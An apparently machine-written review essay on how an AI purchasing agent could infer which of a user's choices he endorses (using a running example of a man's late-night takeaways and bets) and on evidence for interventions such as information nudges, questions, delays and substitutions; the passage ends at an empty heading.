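The rule ranks one option above another only if no change in ancillary conditions reverses the choice. Callum always takes better odds over worse ones on the same match, so the rule counts better odds as better for him. But he chooses "no bet" on Sunday and "bet" on Monday, so the rule doesn't rank those two. An agent that followed the rule would search every bookmaker for the best odds on the £50 bet but have no basis for advising him whether to place it. Ordinary shopping agents already behave this way.

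Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of reversal. Some people would trust the earlier choice, because distance keeps temptation from interfering, while others would trust the later one, because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel prefer to accept the ambiguity, since choices alone can't settle the matter. They do allow an analyst to discard some choices on other grounds, such as when a situation confuses or manipulates the chooser. If the betting app misstated the odds, the analyst would discard Monday's choice, but the case for discarding it is much weaker if Callum was just excited.

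Treating "a bet chosen on Monday" and "a bet chosen on Sunday" as different goods would make Callum's choices consistent, but Bernheim and Rangel argue that it would also make them useless to anyone deciding for him. A bet that Callum chooses on Monday would be a different good from one that someone else chooses for him on Monday, and he has never ranked the second kind. This objection applies directly to a purchasing agent, whose purpose is to choose for the consumer.

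Their caution is reasonable for economists writing about welfare. It is harder for an agent to be this cautious at eleven o'clock, because it follows Monday's choice if it places the bet and Sunday's if it delays.

### Is there a consistent shopper underneath?

All the accounts that correct people's choices assume that a consistent set of preferences will remain once ignorance, haste and temptation are removed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, think this is a mistake. They argue that behavioural economists imagine a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a psychological shell and try to work out what that chooser wants, although psychology gives no reason to believe such a chooser exists.

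Much of their case rests on experiments in which people's preferences depend on the situation and neither preference is clearly a mistake. In one, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. Other students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Everyone could leave with either a mug or cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. The difference is hard to defend, and it is just as hard to say which figure is what the mug was really worth to them.

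Infante and colleagues argue that better reasoning wouldn't remove the problem. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact, but leave his feelings unchanged. This SuperReasoner knows exactly how cake would please him and how fruit would help his health, but he still has no formula for weighing that pleasure against his health. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he can take whichever is in front, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of reasoning. Similarly, if Callum picks whichever of noodles or dumplings the agent lists first, he may have no true preference that the agent could use to decide the order.

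Sometimes a question creates the preference it seems to uncover. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) cites psychological work on preferences that people construct only when asked about them. He imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and becomes frustrated with it only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Thinking it over, she decides that she wants to paint. Her wish is sincere, but she did not have it before her colleague asked.

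Even an expert's conclusions can depend on how they reflect. Infante and colleagues describe how the statistician Leonard Savage first preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these choices violated his own theory of rational choice. Savage's mistake, according to that theory, is easier to see if each option is a lottery with 100 tickets. In each pair, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option he picks, and the other 11 offer the same choice in both pairs. Savage considered those 11 tickets alone, found that he preferred the safer option and reversed his second answer. He felt that he had corrected an error, but nothing showed that he had to start from the tickets. Someone who trusted the second answer more could have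 revised the first.

The critique is strongest for ordinary matters of taste, and Infante and colleagues grant some of its limits. When energy suppliers sell the same power on different tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one has made a mistake by any sensible measure. The forgotten subscriptions in the previous section are similar, as is Callum's belief that he will break even. Infante and colleagues also accept that a model of two competing systems, one far-sighted and one impulsive, may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit.

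The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize, agrees with them that people have no rational agent hidden inside them, but he denies that correcting preferences requires one. In his example, a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one. Hausman argues that these attitudes are enough to show that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden concede that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking, but they maintain that his example makes sense only if the hidden agent is assumed.

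*The Econ within or the Econ above* develops Hausman's side of the argument. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their beliefs, aims and preferences fit together. On this account, a person's corrected preferences are those of the most similar version of them whose attitudes fit together. This doesn't assume an inner reasoner, but it can give more than one answer. Callum wants to save £600 a month and wants to chase his losses. He would become consistent if he either stopped wanting to chase his losses or lowered his savings target to £550. If the two changes are equally small, the account doesn't determine which preferences are his corrected ones. The paper acknowledges this difficulty.

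The critics offer the most useful suggestion for a purchasing agent. Infante and colleagues don't object to a professional tidying up a client's inconsistent preferences in order to act on them, provided that nobody presents the result as a discovery about what the client truly wants. An agent can likewise tell Callum "On Sunday you asked me to hold bets like this one", which he can check, rather than "You don't really want this", because there may be no fact about what he really wants. It also matters less that the agent's question helped to create Sunday's answer, since people create their promises too and can still be bound by them.

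### Why should Sunday outrank Monday?

Under the formula for present bias, Callum gives the same answer on Sunday, on Saturday and a month earlier, which is a reason to side with the planner. He disagrees only when he is about to bet, and his other selves have to live with the smaller deposit. People also seem to give their planning selves some authority, as the phone users did when they chose to limit their later use.

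The vote isn't entirely fair, because the earlier Callums don't get to watch the match with money on it. Someone who planned every evening in advance might save a lot of money but have little fun.

How people feel when they make a plan also affects what they choose, even a week in advance. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. If Callum plans his groceries after a large Sunday roast, his appetite at the time may affect the plan as much as it affected his choice of noodles on Tuesday.

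Sometimes the considered judgement is also the worse one. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, a student who firmly believes that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. She becomes restless and sad, for reasons that do count against staying, and one day she quits on impulse. Emily thinks she is being irrational. Arpaly argues that leaving is more rational than following her best judgement would have been, because her feelings were responses to reasons that she had left out of her judgement.

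Callum might similarly resolve one month to stop all takeaways, including Friday's curry. He orders it anyway and feels weak, but curry night is the only evening he spends with anyone that week. An agent that enforced his budget would be holding him to a bad plan when his impulse was good. Watson also allows for this, pointing out that people can feel guilt that comes only from their upbringing and that their own judgement doesn't support. A man whose parents thought gambling wicked may feel bad about a £10 bet and, if asked, see nothing wrong with it.

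None of this makes impulses wiser in general. Emily's feelings responded to facts about her life, while Callum's urge to chase £10 responds to money he has already lost. One way to tell such cases apart is to ask whether the person would keep each judgement after considering the other. If Callum realises on Sunday that the curry is his only company, he will probably put it back in the budget, but he will probably keep the betting ban even if he is reminded how badly he wanted his £10 back. His Sunday judgement should therefore take priority on the bet but not on the curry. Repeated attempts also matter, since ten failed efforts to stop chasing losses are better evidence of what someone endorses than a single resolution.

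### Systems that change what people want to want

Software can strengthen, frustrate or even prompt Callum's wishes about his own desires, which have so far been treated as coming from him alone. Brown examines this influence in the systems that choose what people see on social media. He thinks being true to oneself consists partly of acting on desires one endorses, an idea he takes from Frankfurt, and partly of understanding oneself.

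He thinks current systems fail on the first count by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking. A simplified ranking formula that Brown quotes adds points for predicted likes, comments, shares and viewing time, and subtracts them for clickbait and low-quality news. It has no term for whether the viewer wants to be someone who watches such things. A shopping agent that learned only from Callum's betting history would likewise treat both his £10 bets and his £50 bets as things he wants.

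On the second count, Brown is more hopeful. He cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The recommendations led her to question her sexuality but didn't settle the question for her. He contrasts her with an invented user, Farah, a progressive Muslim. The system shows Farah conservative religious posts because of where she lives, but she concludes from them that she must behave like a conservative and begins to avoid her relatives. A purchasing agent could mislead Callum in the same way if it told him that he bets like a problem gambler when half the bets on the account were his flatmate's.

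Brown therefore wants systems that let users state what they would like to see and that explain each recommendation well enough for users to judge it. He admits that many people ignore the controls they already have. He also sees a tension between the two aims, because House might never have asked for the recommendations that taught her something. An agent that held Callum strictly to last Sunday's goals could likewise keep him from the purchase that would have changed his mind about them. Brown's evidence is a few stories and thought experiments, so it doesn't show how often either thing happens. But it supports having the agent tell Callum why it is holding a bet, since he can correct a mistaken reason only if he hears it.

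## How can an agent learn what a person endorses?

Before an agent can hold a bet and tell Callum why, it has to work out which bets he would want it to hold. It could study his past purchases, which are the easiest evidence to collect but the hardest to interpret. It could also look at what he returned or cancelled and how he later rated what he bought. Or it could ask him to write instructions, predict how much he will like a purchase, or talk through his reasons in an interview.

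### What a purchase history leaves out

Callum's purchase history is long and accurate, and collecting it takes no effort from him. It is good evidence where his Sunday and Tuesday answers agree, such as on how spicy he likes his noodles, but it can't show whether he wanted to order noodles at all.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to that of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps. A guest who has eaten nearly all of them may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take them away. A host who goes by what the guest ate will refill the bowl in both cases.

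Their model describes a person working through a stream of items, such as videos, while two systems share control. If an item appeals to the impulsive system, the person moves on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective system decides whether to stay, allowing for what the impulsive system is likely to do later. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual ones, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would dispute. The model has four variables:

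- v is the average value of an item while the reflective system still wants more.
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that the reflective system wants another.
- p, the moreishness, is the chance that the impulsive system takes the next item regardless.
- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing.

A session then has two phases. At first the person is glad to be there, for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. After that they have had enough but carry on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, gaining nothing and losing W each time. Adding the phases gives

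length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective system doesn't start the session.

Suppose Callum uses an app that offers small bets throughout a match, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. He wants two bets on average. The table shows what happens as the app becomes more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Bets he wants | Bets he doesn't want | Bets on record | Benefit |
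|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | He stays away | He stays away | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the third, his betting triples and his benefit disappears. At 0.9 he would expect nine unwanted bets and a benefit of −5, so he doesn't open the app. Anyone watching his bets would see them rise steadily and then stop. The real losses would be larger, because the model includes only the time spent on unwanted bets, not the money.

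The same record of six bets could also occur when betting is good for Callum. If p were 0 and q were 5/6, he would want all six bets and gain 12 from them.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a helpful outsider, such as a browser plug-in that reordered someone's feed according to their past activity, would have the same trouble. A purchasing agent that learned only from receipts would too. Receipts can mislead even when nothing was bought on impulse, because people sometimes need more of a worse product. Someone who buys four pairs of cheap headphones in a year because they keep breaking appears to like headphones more than someone who bought one good pair.

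Asking Callum how many bets he wanted to place can resolve much of the ambiguity. If he typically places six and says he wanted two, then four were unwanted, so p/(1 − p) is 4 and p is 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing wanted and actual use like this. They also suggest observing what people do after a pause, since those who still want more will continue and those who were merely hooked are more likely to leave. But they warn against simply minimising unwanted use, because never opening the app would achieve that.

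### Returns, cancellations and coming back

Returning or cancelling something takes effort and a second decision, often in a calmer moment. If Callum sends back a £90 jacket he ordered at midnight, that suggests he regrets buying it, though the jacket may just have been too small. He can't return noodles or a settled bet, so this evidence is missing for the purchases he most regrets. A subscription he hasn't cancelled shows very little, because he may have forgotten about it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people also quit late, after the benefit has gone.

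Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look instead at whether people come back. They assume that an impulsive visit makes another visit likelier only for a short while, whereas a visit that did the person some good has a longer effect. In their model, the rate of visits at any moment is

base rate + the sum, over past visits, of a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here s is the time since the past visit, a₁ is the average number of further visits that its impulsive appeal sets off, and a₂ is the average number that its benefit sets off. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, which are 4 and 1 in the main simulations. After one unit of time, about 2% of the impulsive effect and 37% of the benefit's effect remain, so later return visits are better evidence of benefit.

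Agarwal and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two effects, given enough data on visits and if their assumptions hold. They tested it only on simulated visits. It recovered the simulated user's preferences when the two effects faded at clearly different speeds, and failed when they faded at the same speed. One test used 1,024,000 visits by a single simulated user, which would take Callum about 4,900 years at four takeaways a week. Less data might be enough. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but the agent would then be learning partly about other people.

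The bigger problem for Callum is that the model leaves out long-term addictive use. A man who chases his losses may return to the bookmaker every week for years, and the method would count those visits as a sign of lasting benefit. It would also undervalue a good washing machine, whose buyer has no reason to come back for a decade.

### What people choose and how they rate it

Ratings offer another way to separate benefit from impulse. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) describe each item by its enrichment (its real value to the person) and its temptation (its immediate appeal). Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards. The key assumption is that enrichment counts for more in the rating than in the choice, because people usually rate things more thoughtfully than they pick them.

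Suppose that enrichment makes up a quarter of the score when Callum chooses a meal and three-quarters when he rates it.

| Meal | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing | Score when rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lentil soup | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Dumplings | 6 | 9 | 8.25 | 6.75 |

An agent that knew the weights and both scores for the noodles could solve two equations for the two unknowns. In practice, it sees only his choices and ratings, and must estimate everything else from many of them. It can't rely on the ratings alone, because some of the temptation carries over into them and puts the dumplings above the soup.

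The table also shows why an agent shouldn't always suggest the best meal. If it suggests soup, Callum orders noodles anyway and gets an enrichment of 2, but he would accept dumplings and get 6. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose that the agent suggest the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account what the person would likely choose instead. For someone who might otherwise gamble online, that could be an entertaining science programme rather than a lecture.

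The researchers tested their method on 1,000 simulated users choosing among 250 items. In the scenarios they report, it gave users more enrichment than ranking items by ratings, clicks, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It also outperformed the alternatives when it had to estimate enrichment and temptation from past behaviour. But the simulated users behaved as the researchers' model assumes, so the test shows only that the method works if that model is right. A second test used real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The data didn't include which films people were recommended and then chose, so the researchers simulated those choices and assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The method again performed best, but the test involved no live users.

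*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models a reflective system that picks the most useful option and an intuitive system that picks partly at random but favours attractive options. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out how to get what they want. Callum, for example, may burn the rice for a month while teaching himself to cook, even though he doesn't like it burnt, which would make it hard for an agent to infer his preferences by watching him. They prove that some methods can infer such a person's preferences and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

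An agent can also ask. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), for instance, is about letting people control a recommender in ordinary language.

### Written instructions against sample choices

Written instructions can include goals that don't show up on receipts, such as saving for the deposit on a flat, but they leave out whatever the writer didn't think to mention. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover.

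One experiment tested how well an AI agent could predict people's choices from their written instructions, compared with their past choices. The 267 participants first chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar pairs. They had money at stake and could look back at their earlier choices while writing. Later they made 13 new choices. The researchers gave one agent a participant's first 13 choices and another the instructions, and counted how often each predicted the new choices.

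The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent with the instructions was right 71% of the time. An agent with no information about the participant was right 65% of the time, so both kinds of information helped only modestly. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. People seem to have trouble writing good instructions. When an AI model turned the same 13 choices into instructions, those instructions worked about as well as the choices and were more than six times as long as the ones people had written.

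People also couldn't reliably tell which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When asked which agent should act for them, only 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not clearly better than chance.

This is useful evidence about how to communicate a preference, but predicting a person's choices is the wrong target when they may not endorse those choices. Suppose Callum lost a bet on twenty evenings and chased the loss on fifteen of them. An agent that learned from those evenings would always predict another bet and be right 75% of the time. An agent that followed his instruction never to chase losses would match his behaviour only 25% of the time, so it would score much worse on the experiment's measure.

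Something similar may have happened with the lotteries, even though they involved no temptation. The advantage of choices over instructions was greatest among people who often made inconsistent choices like the ones Leonard Savage revised. An agent trained on Savage's first answers would have repeated the pattern he later rejected.

Ellis and Huang leave such conflicts to future research. They note that present bias may make a person's true preferences unclear, which makes it hard to judge an agent at all. Their result still suggests that it would be better to ask Callum to choose between specific baskets on a Sunday afternoon. The agent would get the precision of a choice without the pressure of a Tuesday night. It is unclear whether a few such choices would reveal as much about grocery preferences as they did about lottery preferences.

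### Forecasts of one's own satisfaction

An agent can also ask Callum how much he expects to like something, then check his answer later. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, did this with films. In 2023 and 2024, MovieLens asked its members to predict their ratings of films they said they hadn't seen. For 551 of these predictions, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, typically after about two months.

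Members' guesses correlated at 0.69 with the later ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. MovieLens's own predictions reached only 0.34. The researchers also built stronger recommenders from up to 33 million ratings, including each member's latest ones, whose predictions reached between 0.54 and 0.59. Adding the member's guess to all the information the recommenders used cut the squared error of the forecast by 26%.

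Ellis and Huang found instead that people's behaviour was more informative than their words, but they asked people for something different. Their lottery players had to write down a general rule, while the film fans gave a number for one named film. Chen and colleagues found that a member's earlier guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film in question. They were also predicting how much people liked what they had chosen, which is closer to endorsement than whether they would choose it. An agent should therefore probably ask people about the specific purchase rather than their general principles.

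The recommenders roughly matched the members in some tests. When ranking one member's films, the members' guesses put 72% of pairs in the right order and the stronger recommenders 64–67%, a gap that could be due to chance. On old films with thousands of ratings, the recommenders did at least as well as the members. An agent may be able to predict whether Callum will like a popular pizza without asking him, but it should ask him about a restaurant that opened last week.

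The main drawback is that the prompts demand attention, and members ignored 98.8% of the three million they received. The sample also leans towards films that people wanted to see, since members went on to rate 10% of the films they had expected to give five stars but under 1% of those they had expected to give one. Older research that Chen and colleagues review is less encouraging about how well people know their own tastes. People misjudge how their liking will change with repetition, which matters when someone orders takeaway several times a week. In one study, people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's reaction than from information about the event itself.

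A rating given later can change too. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart, they gave exactly the same score only 49% of the time. A score for enjoyment may also fail to show what a person endorses. Callum could give the noodles five stars and still wish he had eaten the dumplings and kept the £18, so the agent needs to ask whether he would want the same order again on a similar night.

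The agent should treat bets differently, because the American bettors were badly wrong about their returns. Callum can probably predict how exciting he will find a match, but the agent should calculate the expected loss itself.

### Interviews

Interviews can bring out reasons, which none of the other evidence does well. Callum's receipts show a curry every Friday, but only he can explain why it matters to him. An interview also makes it easiest for him to present himself as he would like to be.

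Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid this problem. They surveyed and interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said that they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with poor sources. Each participant designed a news feed for an invented person instead of describing their own ideal habits. Participants considered these feeds more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement, and the feeds' sources were more reliable. Participants also kept posts that the invented person would find entertaining or relevant.

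The study can't show how common the conflict is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have it. Designing for someone else also introduces a bias. Callum might want an agent to hold a friend who is saving for a flat to a stricter budget than he would accept himself. Kim and colleagues' method is most useful to an agent as a check. If Callum would let his friend have a takeaway on a bad night but says he wants none himself, the agent should ask him about the difference.

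### A procedure for Callum

An agent could combine these sources in six steps. Nobody has tested the combination, and every step can go wrong.

1. Group the last three months of orders and bets by situation, such as the hour, the day and whether he had just lost a bet. The agent may count his flatmate's bets as his, or fail to notice that he ordered noodles mainly on nights when he worked late.

2. On a Sunday afternoon, ask him to choose in about six specific cases. One might be a third takeaway that week for £18, or dumplings from the freezer and £18 towards the deposit. For bets, tell him the average loss. He may give the answers he thinks he ought to give, so a couple of the questions should be about a friend in his position.

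3. Before a small sample of purchases, ask how glad of them he expects to be the next day, from one to five. He will ignore most of these questions, and the purchases he does answer about may not be typical. An answer at 11.20 at night may also reflect his hunger more than his judgement.

4. A day or two after each takeaway in the sample, ask for a score on the same scale and whether he would want the same order on a similar night. A bad day at work could lower both answers. After a bet, give his answer weight only if it goes against the result.

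5. Draft a rule, show him the evidence and let him correct it. The agent might report that he was glad of nine out of ten Friday curries but only three out of fourteen late weeknight orders, and ask whether it should query the late ones. Fourteen orders are not many. Even if they were a random sample, the true share he is glad of could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 51%. He may also accept the wording just because it is already there.

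6. Let some late orders through without a query and keep asking about them afterwards. If the agent stopped every order that its rule covered, it would never see the ones that could prove the rule wrong. Its questions may also change what Callum wants, so if he agrees with the rule in the third month, that is weaker evidence than his answers in the first.

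## What can an agent do when a person is about to buy something they may regret?

Suppose Callum has agreed that late weeknight takeaways are worth reconsidering before he orders them. At 11.20 on Tuesday night he asks for noodles, and the agent can respond in at least six ways. The table lists them roughly in order of force, meaning how hard each one makes it for him to get the noodles if he still wants them.

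| Response | What the agent does | What Callum must do to get the noodles |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows that this is his third order this week | Nothing extra |
| Ask | Asks if he will be glad of it tomorrow | Answer the question or dismiss it |
| Delay | Holds the order for ten minutes | Wait |
| Substitute | Offers the dumplings in his freezer first | Turn down the dumplings |
| Confirm | Fills the basket but doesn't pay | Approve the payment |
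| Refuse | Doesn't order | Order them himself |

The order is debatable, since some people would rather tap a button than wait ten minutes. A more forceful response can also have less effect than a gentler one.

### Giving information

Telling Callum about his third order is a nudge, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work on average. In 2022, Mertens and co-authors pooled more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of d = 0.43, meaning that the nudged and un-nudged groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, the average nudged person ends up ahead of about 67% of people who weren't nudged, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

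Journals are more likely to publish trials that worked, so an average of published trials can be much too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this by combining several models of how failed trials go unpublished, giving the most weight to those that fit the data best. The average fell to 0.04, or about 52% in the same terms. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections to the same data and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Mertens and co-authors had calculated that the average would be 0.08 if the bias was severe and 0.31 if moderate, but they based their conclusions on the uncorrected figure.

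For nudges overall, the corrected data favoured neither an effect nor the absence of one, so "no evidence" doesn't mean that nudges have been proved useless. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that the effect was real. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* also warns that a correction will mislead if its assumptions about the missing trials are wrong. Still, the average nudge probably has a far smaller effect than the original figure suggested.

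The breakdown by type is more useful for designing an agent. These are Maier and colleagues' averages before and after correction, with examples of what each type might mean for Callum.

| Type of nudge | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A count of this week's orders | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance | A reminder of his savings plan | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure | Dumplings selected unless he changes it | 0.58 | 0.12 |
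| All | | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The corrected data are strong evidence that the average effect is zero for nudges that provide information and for nudges of any type about money, so a line about Callum's deposit is one of the least promising things the agent could show him. Changing the structure of the choice looks better, though the true average effect could be anywhere from 0 to 0.43. Szaszi and colleagues also make an exception for defaults, which they think can have large and consistent effects.

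Effects vary widely around these averages. Szaszi and colleagues calculate that if the true average is 0.08, 95% of studies would have effects within 1.00 of it in either direction, although publication bias may account for much of that spread. Some nudges may therefore work very well and others may backfire, and researchers can barely predict which. Szaszi and colleagues think practitioners expect too much, and cite a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos of trials run by two nudge units, teams that use nudges in public policy.

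An agent has an advantage over those teams because it deals with the same person hundreds of times. It could show Callum the deposit message on half of his late orders, chosen at random, and drop the message if it made no difference.

An agent can also provide information that answers a particular sales pitch. *BuyMate* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool for livestream shopping, where presenters sell products in live video and often offer discounts that soon expire. The design drew on a survey of 116 people, interviews with 21 and workshops with 16. The tool compares the product with others and rewords the presenter's persuasive talk. It might, for example, replace "you'll never see this price again" with the usual price. In a trial with 35 users, the tool reduced impulsive purchases and helped people make their own decisions. This is encouraging, but small trials with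 positive results also made nudges look very effective at first.

### Asking a question

*Online retailer tactics and impulse buying*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that participants in one study wanted tools that would prompt them with questions such as "Do I really need this?" The least popular tools were those that would embarrass or control them, and most participants did not want to need someone else's approval. Forethought's guardian angel can alert a trusted outsider, so it might be better to leave that feature off unless a user asks for it.

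Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Dark patterns in online shopping*, compared questions with other interruptions in an online experiment with 1,945 people. Participants chose the product they most wanted from ten bestsellers. Most then saw a common sales message, such as "Limited Time Offer – Order Soon", and rated their urge to buy from 1 to 7. Some of them rated it again after one of three tasks: watching a two-minute video meant only to make them wait, listing three reasons why they should or shouldn't buy, or counting the 1s in a grid of digits.

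Listing reasons reduced the urge to buy for three of the four sales messages. When the message was a glowing customer review, for example, people who had listed reasons reported an average urge of 4.36, compared with 5.30 for people without a task. Waiting reduced the urge for two of the messages, and counting reduced it for one. None of the tasks clearly reduced it when the message was that only five items were left.

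Sin and colleagues also found that urges fell in every group that did a task, and concluded that any interruption is better than none. That conclusion is too strong, because people without a task rated their urge only once. Some of the fall may have come from answering the same question twice. The experiment also involved no spending, so it shows changes in reported urges but not in purchases.

An AI agent could turn the question into a longer conversation, but that may not help. *Chatbot-Based Future-Thinking Interventions For Reducing Impulsivity and Promoting Healthier Dietary Choices* (Enkmann, Beermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of two chatbots with 381 people. One chatbot played the user's future self, and the other guided the user through exercises in imagining the future. The exercises showed some promise in making the future feel more relatable, but neither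 chatbot affected people's impulsivity or food choices. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes a disappointing result harder to bury, so the trial deserves more weight than its size alone would give it.

Lee, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Who has your back?*, a study of 363 people who faced dark patterns in an online shop. They varied whether support came from another person, an AI system or the shoppers themselves, and whether the message appealed to reason or emotion. AI support reduced people's intention to buy on impulse and did better than support from another person, particularly when it combined persuasive content with appealing pictures. But the researchers measured intentions, which may be easier to change than choices.

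Users can also turn to a chatbot for the answer they want to hear. In *Beyond Tools*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven heavy chatbot users, two of whom had consulted a chatbot about impulse purchases. One, a student, already thought the purchase was irrational and "just needed to hear it out from another being", and she didn't buy the item. The other wanted an excuse to buy, and chose a chatbot over his friends because he expected it to tell him what he wanted to hear.

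If Callum were in the second student's mood, he could argue his way past any question the agent asked. An agent that judged only whether his reasons sounded plausible would probably give in, and a company paid to promote certain goods would have little reason to fix that. The agent would do better to compare his reasons with the exceptions he described on Sunday, which might include "I worked late and there's no food" but probably not "I deserve it."

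### Making people wait

In Sin and colleagues' experiment, waiting helped some people who had no money at stake. Nochenson and Grossklags tested much shorter delays with real money in *I Didn’t Want That! An Experiment on Interventions for Deceptive Post-Transaction Marketing*. They gave each participant $1.50 to buy one song for $0.99 and let them keep the change. After the purchase, a page designed to look like part of the same shop offered a second copy of the song for $0.50. The offer was close to worthless, and anyone who accepted it kept only one cent.

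Before the offer appeared, some participants saw a notice that another company was about to offer them something. The table shows how many people bought the second copy.

| Notice | Bought the second copy |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| Small box on the checkout page | 18.1% |
| Full page for 5 seconds | 16.5% |
| Full page for 10 seconds | 17.7% |
| Full page until the participant clicked "Okay" | 9.0% |

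The delays made no clear difference, while requiring a click roughly halved purchases compared with showing no notice. But only 9 people bought with the click and 17 with no notice, so it is borderline whether chance could explain the difference. It makes sense that a click would work better than a delay, because people can look away while a timer runs but have to press a button themselves.

A second copy of a song tempts few people, so this mostly tested attention. A craving may need a longer wait. After ten minutes Callum is still hungry and the noodles are still close, so present bias affects him about as much as before. A delay reliably changes his answer only if it postpones the meal itself, so that he is choosing in advance, as he was when he made his plan on Monday.

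The agent could hold an order for a jacket until morning with little inconvenience to the buyer, who can wear it for years. But tonight's supper or a bet on tonight's match is no use to him tomorrow, so a delay long enough to work is effectively a refusal. The agent should therefore save long delays for things that will be just as useful the next day.

Delays can also be part of a larger redesign. *I Can't Even Recall What I Bought* describes a modified version of Douyin, the Chinese video app, that gives users more time to decide, adds steps before payment, shows their wallet balance and limits browsing. The study had only 20 participants, too few to measure how much each change contributes.

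### Offering something else

Unlike a reminder about his deposit, offering Callum dumplings gives him something to eat now. The substitute has to be tempting enough for him to accept it, as Anwar and colleagues' model implies.

The wording of an offer can matter more than the facts in it. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports two experiments with 529 people in total, one on instant coffee and one on hotels. Participants stated their preferences and received matching recommendations, each with an AI-written explanation. Some explanations covered only the person's preferences. Others added environmental information, either stated plainly or framed to persuade, or mentioned what other people choose.

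Plain information improved people's opinion of the explanations but barely changed their choices. Framing raised the share of people who chose a more sustainable option to 69%, and mentioning other people's choices raised it to 67%. All the recommendations already suited the participants, so they gave up little by choosing the greener option, and it would be harder to get Callum to give up noodles for dumplings.

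An agent that orders takeaways shouldn't rely on telling people what others choose. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies of such messages about health. The messages had a small average effect, but it disappeared after correction for publication bias, leaving moderate evidence of no effect. Framing did work, but a seller could use the same technique to sell the noodles, and some people would object to it even from an agent on their side.

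But the agent doesn't have to hide what it is doing. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, telling people about a nudge doesn't change how much it influences them, but whether they already wanted the suggested option does. So the agent can tell Callum that it put the dumplings first on purpose, and the suggestion still has a good chance of working because he let the agent buy them on Monday for a night like this.

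### Requiring confirmation

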